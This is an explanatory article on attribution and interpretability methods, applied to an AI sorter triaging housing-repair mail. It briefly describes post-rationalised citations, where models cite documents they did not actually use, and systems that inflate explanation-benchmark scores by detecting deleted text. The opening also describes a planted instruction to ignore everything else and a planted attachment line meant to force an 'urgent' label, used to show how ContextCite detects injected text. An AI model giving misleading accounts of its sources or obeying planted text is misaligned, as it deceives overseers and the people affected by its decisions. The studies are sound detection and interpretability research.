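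They also hid instructions in the context, such as a command to ignore everything else. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A housing office could use ContextCite to find a line planted in an attachment to make the sorter mark the message urgent.

These scores identify text that caused a statement, whereas the citations that many chatbots attach to their answers point to text that supports it. If the sorter misreads "The heating was off last winter" as a current fault, that sentence caused the label without supporting it, and the officer needs to see it. The drawback of ContextCite is the computation it requires, since the program has to fit a new linear model from scratch for every message, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes.

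### Integrated gradients

The methods so far use only the sorter's input text and output probabilities. Integrated gradients also requires the weights, because it uses gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as the numbers representing each token change. A gradient taken only at the complete message can be misleading, because if the sorter is already certain, a tiny change to any token's numbers hardly changes the output, and every part looks unimportant.

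Integrated gradients therefore starts from a baseline input *x*′, often one with all the token numbers set to zero, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, averaging the gradient along the way. For one baseline, the definition that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give reduces to

$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

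A token's score is the sum over the numbers that represent it.

To see the effect, imagine that the office could fade the three parts of the message in gradually, from 0 for absent to 1 for present, and that the probability followed the bonuses worked out above:

$$f(n,b,j) = 0.10 + 0.20n + 0.10b + 0.20nb + 0.20nj + 0.10bj$$

With all three parts at strength α, the gradient for the negation is 0.20 + 0.40α. At the finished message, where α = 1, the gradient is 0.60, the same as the leave-one-out score. Its average along the path is 0.40, which is the Shapley value. Real models are not this simple. Their paths pass through inputs halfway between zero and "didn't", which correspond to no word, and a different baseline would give different scores.

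| Method | Runs of the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per part, plus one | Interface that returns probabilities |
| LIME | One per sampled version, often hundreds or more | Interface that returns probabilities |
| Shapley values | 2<sup>*n*</sup> for exact values, fewer for estimates | Interface that returns probabilities |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the published tests | Interface that returns the probability of a given response |
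| Integrated gradients | Tens to hundreds of steps, however many tokens there are | The weights |

### Checking a selection of words

An explanation often just highlights a few words, without scores. Researchers call the selection a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and defined two measures of whether a rationale *r* also mattered to the model:

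$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(P) - v(P \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(P) - v(r)$$

A rationale is comprehensive if the probability falls sharply without it, and sufficient if it yields nearly the same probability on its own. Both scores measure the drop in probability, so a good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

Suppose an explanation highlights the negation and the baby. Removing both leaves only January, which gives 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Keeping only those two gives 0.60, so the sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Adding January to the explanation would lower the sufficiency score to 0 but leave comprehensiveness at 0.80, because January has no effect once the other two parts are gone. An office that measured only comprehensiveness would therefore conclude that the explanation was complete without January.

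Highlighting the entire message also gets a perfect score on both measures, so any threshold needs a limit on length, such as the maximum of four reasons in the office's acceptance table.

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the words. They removed the top-ranked 1% to 50% of words and averaged the effect on the model. On film reviews, attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages people had marked, but removing LIME's choices affected the model more (comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129). Highlights, like written explanations, can therefore be plausible without being faithful. On a fact-checking dataset, LIME scored 0.212 for comprehensiveness and attention scored 0.037, close to the 0.034 for words picked at random.

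### Why the fact about infants gets no score

Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and ContextCite use only the sorter's probabilities for different versions of the text. Suppose one sorter has learned that cold harms infants, and another has learned only that the word "baby" tends to appear in urgent mail. If both produce the eight probabilities in the table, all four methods give the same scores for both sorters.

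The Shapley values also divide the entire 0.80 among the negation, the baby and January, so a fact that isn't in the message gets no share. Any contribution it made is credited to the parts of the message that triggered it, mostly the sentence about the baby. Integrated gradients uses the model's gradients, but it too can assign scores only to the input. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same limit, because they are measured by deleting parts of the message, and the fact isn't in it.

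The office could add "Cold harms infants" to the message, then delete it and see whether the sorter's decision changes, but the decision may stay the same if the sorter has already learned that fact. The office could learn more by testing a new message, "My newborn is cold", which would distinguish a sorter that matches the word "baby" from one that has learned something about infants in general. To find out how the second sorter uses that knowledge, researchers have to examine and change its activations.

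### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seem to show how much each part of the input mattered. The model already computes them, and a program can easily display them as coloured words. By 2019, many papers on language systems had presented them as an account of what the model used.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that assumption. They mostly used BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions, followed by a single layer of attention over the words. They compared attention's ranking of the words with the rankings from gradients and leave-one-out, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts, it was sometimes below 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed much better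 with each other than either did with attention.

They then changed the attention weights in the trained networks and nothing else. Randomly shuffling these weights often changed the output little, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 on classification tasks, and for many texts they found nearly the largest difference possible. In a negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", but the prediction was the same. Heatmaps of the two sets of weights would have suggested different causes for that prediction, which couldn't both be right.

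Jain and Wallace suggested that this is probably because the numbers at each word already contain information from the surrounding words by the time the network applies attention. Attention to "cold" may therefore reflect information about the broken heating. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

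Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the substitute weights. A network learns its attention weights together with everything else, they argued, so changing them by hand for one text at a time doesn't show that any trained network would behave like that. They ran four experiments of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets the networks did almost as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so attention was doing little there and could not explain much.
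- They trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. On one medical task it varied so much that the substitutes looked unremarkable.
- They gave the learned weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. On the task of recognising diabetes from hospital notes, its score rose from 0.404 with equal weights to 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights.
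- They trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked on several tasks, but the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and most of them were poor guides for the simple network. On film reviews they scored 0.700, below the 0.863 for equal weights.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both found networks that reach the same predictions with different attention, so a heatmap can't be the only faithful account of a decision. But the learned weights weren't arbitrary, since they helped another network that had no access to the original's calculations. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a decision depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. The housing office has to show what produced a label, so it needs a faithful explanation and can't rely on attention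 alone.

Later work narrowed the dispute without ending it. Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that multiplying attention by its gradient predicted a word's importance better than attention alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the search for substitute attention weights to question answering and sentence pairs, but could not produce different weights for those tasks.

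*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raised a more basic problem. The debate had mostly concerned networks with a single attention mechanism, but a transformer has many in every layer, so "the attention on 'baby'" could mean any of hundreds of numbers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged all of them. The average came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini, and an office couldn't know in advance which of the two its own sorter resembles.

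### Disagreement on current models

Methods that use only deletions can disagree too. In the heating message, January scores 0.30 with leave-one-out and 0.15 with Shapley values, and it would score 0 with a method that added each part to the stripped message by itself. All three figures are correct, but a report that labels one of them simply "importance" is misleading. *Order in the Court* (2021), which includes attention in its survey, describes explanation methods in general as "prone to disagreement" in its full title.

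Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods on the newer open models Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. No method was consistently best. On questions about Wikipedia articles, removing the source that ContextCite ranked first caused a drop of 64 on the study's scale for Llama 3 8B, against 39 for AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out. The order reversed for Qwen3 8B, with 62 for ContextCite and 100 for AttriBoT, and both methods produced a drop of 41 for Qwen3 32B. Exact leave-one-out picks the source whose removal causes the largest drop, so no method can beat it on this measure. AttriBoT's lower result on Llama is therefore probably due to its approximation.

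This also shows how much a method's ranking depends on the test. Trinh and colleagues point out that measuring the drop after removing one source favours methods built on leave-one-out, while predicting the effects of random deletions favours ContextCite, which is fitted to predict them. They therefore added a test based on correct answers to multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. It measures how much of the full context's benefit the model keeps when given only the top-ranked segments, and how much it loses without them. A fourth method, TracLLM, which searches long contexts for influential passages, did best in seven of nine comparisons.

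The two halves of that test can come apart. With Qwen3 32B, the single segment that TracLLM ranked first was enough to recover 86% of the benefit, but removing it cost only 25%, because the other segments could supply much of the same information. A tenant's file with three notes about the same broken boiler would probably behave like this, and leave-one-out would give each note a low score. (A low score can also mean that the model already knew what the segment says.)

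These models are open and of modest size. Deletion-based methods can also be used on a larger commercial model if its interface returns the necessary probabilities, but the reversals between three fairly similar models are a reason to test the method again on whichever sorter the office buys.

### What a deletion leaves behind

All methods based on deletion assume that removing words removes information, but removing a negation can reverse the meaning instead. Deleting the "n't" leaves "he did fix it", which means the heating works. The score of 0.60 would then come from comparing broken heating with repaired heating. To compare broken heating with no mention of the heating, the office would have to delete the whole clause, and it might get a different score.

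Deleting single words at random can also produce text like "The man, but he fix. baby is". The sorter's training data will have contained few messages like that, so the broken grammar may affect its output more than the missing facts do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this by deleting whole sentences. They mention replacing sentences with a placeholder as an alternative, but a placeholder is also unusual text.

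A system could raise its scores by detecting whether a text is whole or has been cut. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised ERASER scores this way. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while task performance stayed at 58.2. Explanations made of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. If a vendor's contract pays for high comprehensiveness, the office should check some messages with natural rewritings that would be hard to detect, such as "and he fixed it".

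### The impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a large class of attribution methods can be no better than guessing for some purposes. The result covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

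Suppose the sorter's only input were the indoor temperature. At 14 °C it gives "urgent" a probability of 0.70, compared with an average of 0.50 over the baseline. Completeness requires the temperature's score to equal the difference, +0.20. The score is the same whether the probability rises, falls or stays flat as the temperature increases around 14 °C. A tenant therefore can't tell from the score whether one degree less would have brought an engineer sooner.

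The theorem extends this to many features. Someone looks only at the score and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the actual input, such as rising or falling. Take the worst-case rate of correct answers for each of the two behaviours. Then

$$\text{rate}_1 + \text{rate}_2 \le 1$$

A coin toss also reaches 1. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input, then adjusts their behavior further away, where the baseline lies, so that both get the same score.

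The result holds only if the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, or at least take more than a few values. The baseline must also include values outside the range of interest, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the constructed pairs. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. The result does not hold for models known to be linear.

The result also describes the worst case, which a trained sorter might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with networks trained on tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, could do better on the tables, but no method did better on the images.

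They didn't test text, and the theorem doesn't directly cover parts that are only present or absent, like the three in the heating message. A milder version of the problem still applies, since January's Shapley value of 0.15 doesn't show what happens if the office deletes the date. Their advice also applies, which is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly about exactly that. With three parts this takes eight runs, and the office could keep the table of probabilities next to any scores it reports.

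*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that ordinary linear scores fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scores for whole groups can succeed. In the heating message, that would mean scoring "but he didn't fix it" as one unit, because "didn't" has nothing to negate without the rest of the clause.

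## Telling the document from stored knowledge

Suppose the housing office attaches its repair policy to every message, and under that policy an infant in the home raises a repair's priority. The sorter previously had to supply the importance of infants from stored knowledge, but now it is also in the input. If the sorter marks the tenant's message urgent, it may have applied the policy, relied on what it learned in training about babies and cold, or done both.

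If the office changes the policy next winter, a sorter that uses the policy will follow the change, but one that relies on stored knowledge will carry on as before. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) notes that models often ignore a supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. The source of an answer can also matter legally. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes how Air Canada was held liable after its chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that did not exist.

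The label "urgent" agrees with the policy, but a sorter that ignored the policy could give the same label. Only when the document and stored knowledge would lead to different labels does the label show which one the sorter used. Much of an office's policy restates common sense, so the two often lead to the same label.

### Citing a source and using it

Many systems that answer from documents also cite them, but *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from stored knowledge and then cite a document that happens to agree. An officer who looked up the citation would find the rule about infants, even if that rule had no effect on the label.

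*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation and tests for it with planted text. The researchers took a statement for which the model had cited a document, appended it to another document, such as a randomly chosen one, and checked whether the model cited the altered document. If it did, it might have been citing whatever text matched its answer, but it might also have used the planted statement to produce that answer.

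In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control to an earlier method and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and one did slightly worse. This is expected, because the reward is the same whether an answer comes from the document or from memory.

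### Forcing the model to use one source

One way to identify the source of an answer is to make the document conflict with the model's stored knowledge. Researchers give the model a document that says "The capital of France is Tokyo" and ask for the capital. The answer "Tokyo" must come from the document, and "Paris" from stored knowledge. They can then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the source from the model's activations. But every training example contains a contradiction, so the probe may learn to recognise how the model resolves contradictions. It may therefore not work on the tenant's message and the policy, which don't contradict anything.

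Brink and colleagues avoid contradictions by making sure that only one source is available. Their pipeline, AttriWiki, has four steps:

1. A helper model picks up to three names from a Wikipedia passage.
2. The model under test has to supply each name without seeing the passage, in response to three different prompts. If it succeeds even once, the name counts as known.
3. If the name is known, the helper removes it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If the name is unknown, the helper leaves it in and removes a different name, so the model has to take it from the passage.
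4. The helper adds an unfinished sentence that calls for the name. The model completes it while the researchers record its activations.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main probe combines the activations $h_\ell$ from all layers and turns the result into a probability that the answer came from stored knowledge:

$$\bar h = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot \bar h + b))}$$

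Training sets *w*, *b* and the layer weights α, which add up to 1. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 (1 is perfect) on activations at the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 on activations at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording was enough to predict some of the answers but far from all of them.

Without retraining, the probe identified the source correctly in 92% to nearly 100% of cases on two other sets of questions. These results are less impressive than they look, because every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer and no question in the other had a passage. A probe that only detected whether there was a passage would have scored 100%. Brink and colleagues checked for this by pairing facts the model knew with unrelated passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to stored knowledge.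 But accuracy fell to 72% when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words.

On an existing test with contradictions, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, against 0.64 to 0.76 for a probe trained on contradictions. It did much worse on facts about companies and their products, scoring as low as 0.37 for one model. The researchers attribute this to AttriWiki having almost no such facts. AttriWiki also contains nothing like a housing office's mail.

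AttriWiki also leaves out cases like the heating message, where either source is sufficient. When the researchers tried the probe on such cases, it attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. They conclude that models tend to use the passage when either source would do. This may be true, but the figure can't be checked because nobody knows the actual source of those answers. The probe might also have responded to the answer's presence in the passage, as it evidently did in some cases with unrelated passages.

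To use this method, an office would need access to its sorter's activations and a new probe for each model. Each probe takes about ten hours on one graphics processor and costs a few dollars. Brink and colleagues also say that the probe struggles when the answer contains no clear name, so it may struggle with a label such as "urgent".

### Deleting a document the model doesn't need

The office could instead delete the policy and see how far the probability of "urgent" falls. Here are illustrative results for two sorters, only one of which has learned that cold harms infants:

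| Sorter | Policy attached | Policy deleted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not learned the fact | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Has learned the fact | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

ContextCite and other methods based on deletion would give the policy a score near zero for the second sorter. That sorter may not have used the policy, or it may have used the policy when it was present and relied on stored knowledge once it was deleted. The office can't tell which, because it can delete the policy but not what the sorter learned in training.

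Trinh and colleagues dealt with this by controlling what their models learned. They trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts and kept the original versions for comparison. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they assembled six passages, three from that collection and three from another not used in this training. To test whether attribution methods could separate the sources, they used only questions that the original model got wrong without the passages and the further-trained model got right.

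Attribution methods produce scores rather than identify sources, so the researchers converted the scores into labels. If a passage had little effect on the answer, they assumed the model had already stored its content. The best of the four methods labelled 52% of the passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The extra training also changed which passages ranked highest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the original and further-trained models was only 0.34 to 0.56.

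None of the methods was built to label sources, and the researchers devised the conversion rule themselves, so the result doesn't show that the methods fail at what they were designed for. The researchers' correct labels also record which collection a passage came from, not what the model used. A passage from the training collection was in the prompt too, so the model could have read it there. Still, the result means that the office can't treat a low score for the policy as evidence that the sorter relied on stored knowledge.

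### Asking the model where the answer came from

The officer could also ask the sorter whether it used the policy. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models answer such questions. They let a model answer a factual question, changed part of its internal state, and then asked it for the answer's source. They call this reply a source report.

The changes were to the model's cache, which stores a key and a value for every token at every layer. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. Both depend on the preceding text, so the same question and answer can have different cached keys and values in two runs if the documents before them differ.

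The researchers used 155 candidate facts and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The model saw a one-sentence document, then a question such as "What is the capital of France?":

| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
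| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

The paper considers three explanations for these reports. When asked for the source, the model might reread the document and check whether it supports the answer. It might judge whether the answer fits its stored knowledge. Or it might use a trace that the earlier computation left in the cache.

To test whether the model rereads the document when reporting its source, the researchers waited until it had answered "Tokyo", then deleted the document's cached states or replaced them with those of the sentence about Canada. Every report still named the document as the source. The researchers also inserted "The capital of France is Paris" after the model had answered "Paris" from memory, and every report still named the model's own knowledge. The models could quote the replacement when asked, so they had access to it.

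To test whether the model was only judging "Paris" against stored knowledge, they took two runs in which it had answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one with the sentence about snow. They copied the cached states of the question and answer from one run to the other and left the document alone. If the model had only been judging the answer, its report would have stayed the same. It changed to match the copied states in every case, for all four models. Copying states between runs of the same kind did not change the report. With Wikipedia paragraphs as documents, the report followed the copied states in 97.2% to 100% of cases.

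That leaves the trace as the explanation. Neither rereading nor judging is a complete explanation, but either could still contribute to the trace while the model is answering.

In the two smaller models, the researchers calculated the average difference between the cached values from runs with supporting documents and those from runs with irrelevant ones. Adding or subtracting this difference after the answer reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports when the change was large enough, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. When they made the same change while the model was still answering, the answer itself often switched source. Answers switched from document to memory in 71% of cases for one model and 51% for the other, although the models were instructed to use the document. Answers switched from memory to document in 85% and 73% of cases. Random changes during answering switched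 up to 24% of answers.

The reports therefore depend on something related to how the model chose its source. At least for these one-word reports, this is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs.

Afendulev and colleagues' study doesn't show how often source reports are right, because they kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, and they used a single wording for the source question. When the document says "Paris", nobody knows which report would be correct, because the models can also answer that question from memory. The heating message has the same problem, since both the policy and stored knowledge support "urgent". The researchers leave open whether the trace records that a supporting document was available, that the model used it, or both.

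If the officer asks in a fresh conversation, she has to include the policy as well as the date, or the cache can't contain any trace of the policy.

### Tracing stored knowledge to training text

If the label came from stored knowledge, the office might want to know which training texts were responsible. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if its developers had trained it without a particular text. In the form given by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of training text *z* on output *z*′ is

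$$I(z,z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta,z)$$

*L* is the model's prediction error on a text, and each gradient ∇ gives the direction in parameter space in which that error rises fastest. *H* describes how the gradient of the average training error changes as the parameters θ change. A high positive score means the model would probably predict *z*′ less well if it had not been trained on *z*.

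*H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the error, which it rarely does. Removing one text may also change nothing if many others contain the same fact, as they surely do for babies and cold.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores by training small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retraining them without the sentences that supported certain facts. This had surprisingly little effect. For the model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. They also looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for the facts that only the full model had learned. At most 26% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. The figure was 35% on another collection of texts and reached 86%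 for one grammatical pattern.

With one of the methods, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half of the fact. Such sentences could still influence the model, because seeing "Paris" often may make it more likely to answer "Paris". But a list of sentences that mention babies wouldn't show an officer where the sorter learned that cold harms them. The problem seems to persist in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

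Searching the training data for text that resembles the output takes less computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) matches text by meaning and calls the result a proxy for influence, not a causal account. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for exact wording across all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data behind OLMo, a family of open models. It finds the longest stretches of a response that also occur word for word in the data, keeps the rarest, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and response. Because the developers sorted the data in advance, this takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

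A match can help the user check facts, since they can open the document and see where a claim appears. But Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. The same phrase may occur in thousands of other documents, and the model might have produced it without having seen this one.

Text matching can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables and other identifiers. In longer snippets, the new names broke up the matching text, and the true source no longer ranked first. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture of which data mattered.

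The tenant's label is too short for such a search, because the word "urgent" alone would match an enormous number of documents. The office could search for a sentence from the sorter's explanation, such as "Infants lose heat quickly", and would probably find pages of advice for parents. But those pages would match the wording of the explanation, which the sorter wrote after choosing the label.

### Testing whether the sorter follows the policy

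The office can learn more by changing the policy and running the tenant's message again. Suppose two sorters give these illustrative probabilities of "urgent":

| Policy attached | Sorter A | Sorter B |
|---|---|---|
| An infant raises priority | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| No mention of infants | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| An infant does not raise priority | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The two sorters respond alike when the rule is deleted, but when it is reversed, Sorter B follows the reversed rule and Sorter A barely responds. The policy therefore probably had little effect on Sorter A's original label. Sorter A may not have relied on knowledge about infants, though, because a sorter that reacts only to failed visits would produce similar numbers. To check this, the office should also run each version without the sentence about the baby.

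It should also try a rule that the sorter can't have learned in training, such as giving priority to homes with a blue front door. If adding a blue door to a routine message then leads the sorter to mark it urgent, the sorter can apply the policy. This is a useful check on Sorter A, which might have ignored the reversed rule only because it conflicted with stored knowledge.

Sorter B follows the policy when the policy conflicts with stored knowledge. When the two agree, as they do for the tenant's message, the sorter could have used either or both, and these tests can't show which. The office can still tell the tenant that the policy gives priority to homes with infants, because that is true and justifies the label. It can add that the sorter changed its label when the rule was reversed, but it shouldn't claim that the rule caused the sorter to label this message urgent.

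## Tracing the decision inside the model

Suppose the sorter explains its label by saying, "'It' refers to the heating and 'didn't' negates the repair, so the heating is still broken." This is a claim about steps inside the model, so comparing outputs can't confirm it, as Parcalabescu and Frank objected. Testing it requires examining and changing the model's activations, so the office needs either an open model or a vendor that will run the test.

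### Reading grammar from activations

Engineers can also look for grammar with probes, the small classifiers that Brink and colleagues used to predict where an answer came from. They might collect 2,000 messages, half about broken heating and half about working heating, and record the activation at the end of the relevant sentence at one layer. They then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If it classifies, say, 95% of new messages correctly, something in that activation distinguishes the two groups.

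But the probe may have done much of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To measure the skill, they train the same probe on a control task. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. These tags contain no grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

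$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe that scores 95% on real tags and 60% on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 93% on random tags, its 95% on real tags would provide little information about the model.

Control tasks also have problems. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. An activation usually identifies the word, and a random tag depends only on the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task,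 so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag.

A control can instead target a suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a reasoning trace will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the trace succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the heating probe, the obvious shortcut is detecting the word "didn't". Engineers should test the probe on messages such as "He didn't charge me and the heating works", where the negation has nothing to do with the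 repair.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models complete phrases such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A simple classifier could already detect negation almost perfectly from the activations at layer 4. Yet Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer for only 50.5% of the negated prompts, compared with 95.2% of the prompts without negation.

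### Copying one activation across

Activation patching replaces an activation to test whether it affects the output. The engineers need a second message that differs from the tenant's in one respect, such as "The heating man came, and he fixed it. The baby is cold." Suppose the score for "urgent" is 2.0 above the score for "routine" on the tenant's message and 2.0 below it on the second. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

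1. Run the tenant's message and save every activation.
2. Run the "fixed it" message and record the gap between the two scores.
3. Run the "fixed it" message again, but at one token and one layer, replace the activation with the saved one. Let the model compute the rest as usual.
4. Record the new gap, then repeat for other tokens and layers.

If *g* is the gap, the share of the difference that the copied activation restores is

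$$R = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}$$

| Where the engineers copy the activation | Gap afterwards | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop after "fix it", layer 8 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| "baby", layer 8 | −1.8 | 0.05 |
| Last token, layer 8 | −1.6 | 0.10 |
| Last token, layer 24 | 1.8 | 0.95 |

For the first row, the calculation is (1.0 + 2.0) / (2.0 + 2.0) = 0.75. At layer 8, most of the relevant difference between the messages is at the full stop. By layer 24, the model has moved it to the last token, where it computes the label. A high share at the last token is less informative near the final layer, because the copied activation already contains an almost finished decision.

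The two messages have different numbers of tokens, so their positions are harder to match. The full stop can be matched here because both versions have one in the same place. Researchers usually avoid the problem by writing pairs of equal length, as Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) did in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*.

The 0.75 shows where the difference is, but doesn't establish what the activation there represents. "Didn't fix it" implies both that the heating is broken and that a visit failed, and the activation could represent either. The engineers can separate the two with a third message that doesn't mention a visit: "Our heating has been off since Sunday. The baby is cold." They copy the activation at its first full stop into the "fixed it" run. The gap should rise again if the sorter uses a general representation of broken heating, and barely move if it represents only failed visits.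 Little or no change would be weaker evidence, though, because the sorter might represent broken heating differently in different sentences.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) patched GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, on the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. One attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer) restored 1.02 of the difference by itself, and another had the opposite effect. A share above 1 means that the copied part more than restores the difference. The shares need not add up to 1, for much the same reason that leave-one-out scores don't add up to the total effect.

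The engineers can also copy the activation in the opposite direction, from the "fixed it" run into the run on the tenant's message, to test whether the label depends on it. The two tests can give different results if another part of the model can produce the same label. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites findings that researchers can remove most of a model's attention heads without a catastrophic loss of performance. So if removing one head doesn't change the label, that head may still have contributed to it.

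Patching also takes a lot of computation. Testing each of 40 layers at each of 25 tokens takes 1,000 runs for a single pair of messages.

### Negation, pronouns and agreement in recent models

Researchers have used these methods to study several of the analyses claimed in the sorter's explanation. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model processes "not Y" by suppressing words related to Y or by constructing a representation of "not Y" and promoting words that fit it. They found evidence of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but more evidence for the second. Early layers move information about "not" to the phrase it negates, and middle layers (around layer 14 in Llama) carry the combined result to the last token. When the researchers translated the middle layers' output into the words it favoured, "not gas" gave "solid" and "not in Asia" gave "America".

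A language model acting as judge found words related to "not Y" among those the layers favoured in over 80% of the examples, and words related to Y among those they pushed down in over 30%. The test behind the first figure was lenient, since one related word among the top ten at any of nine layers was enough.

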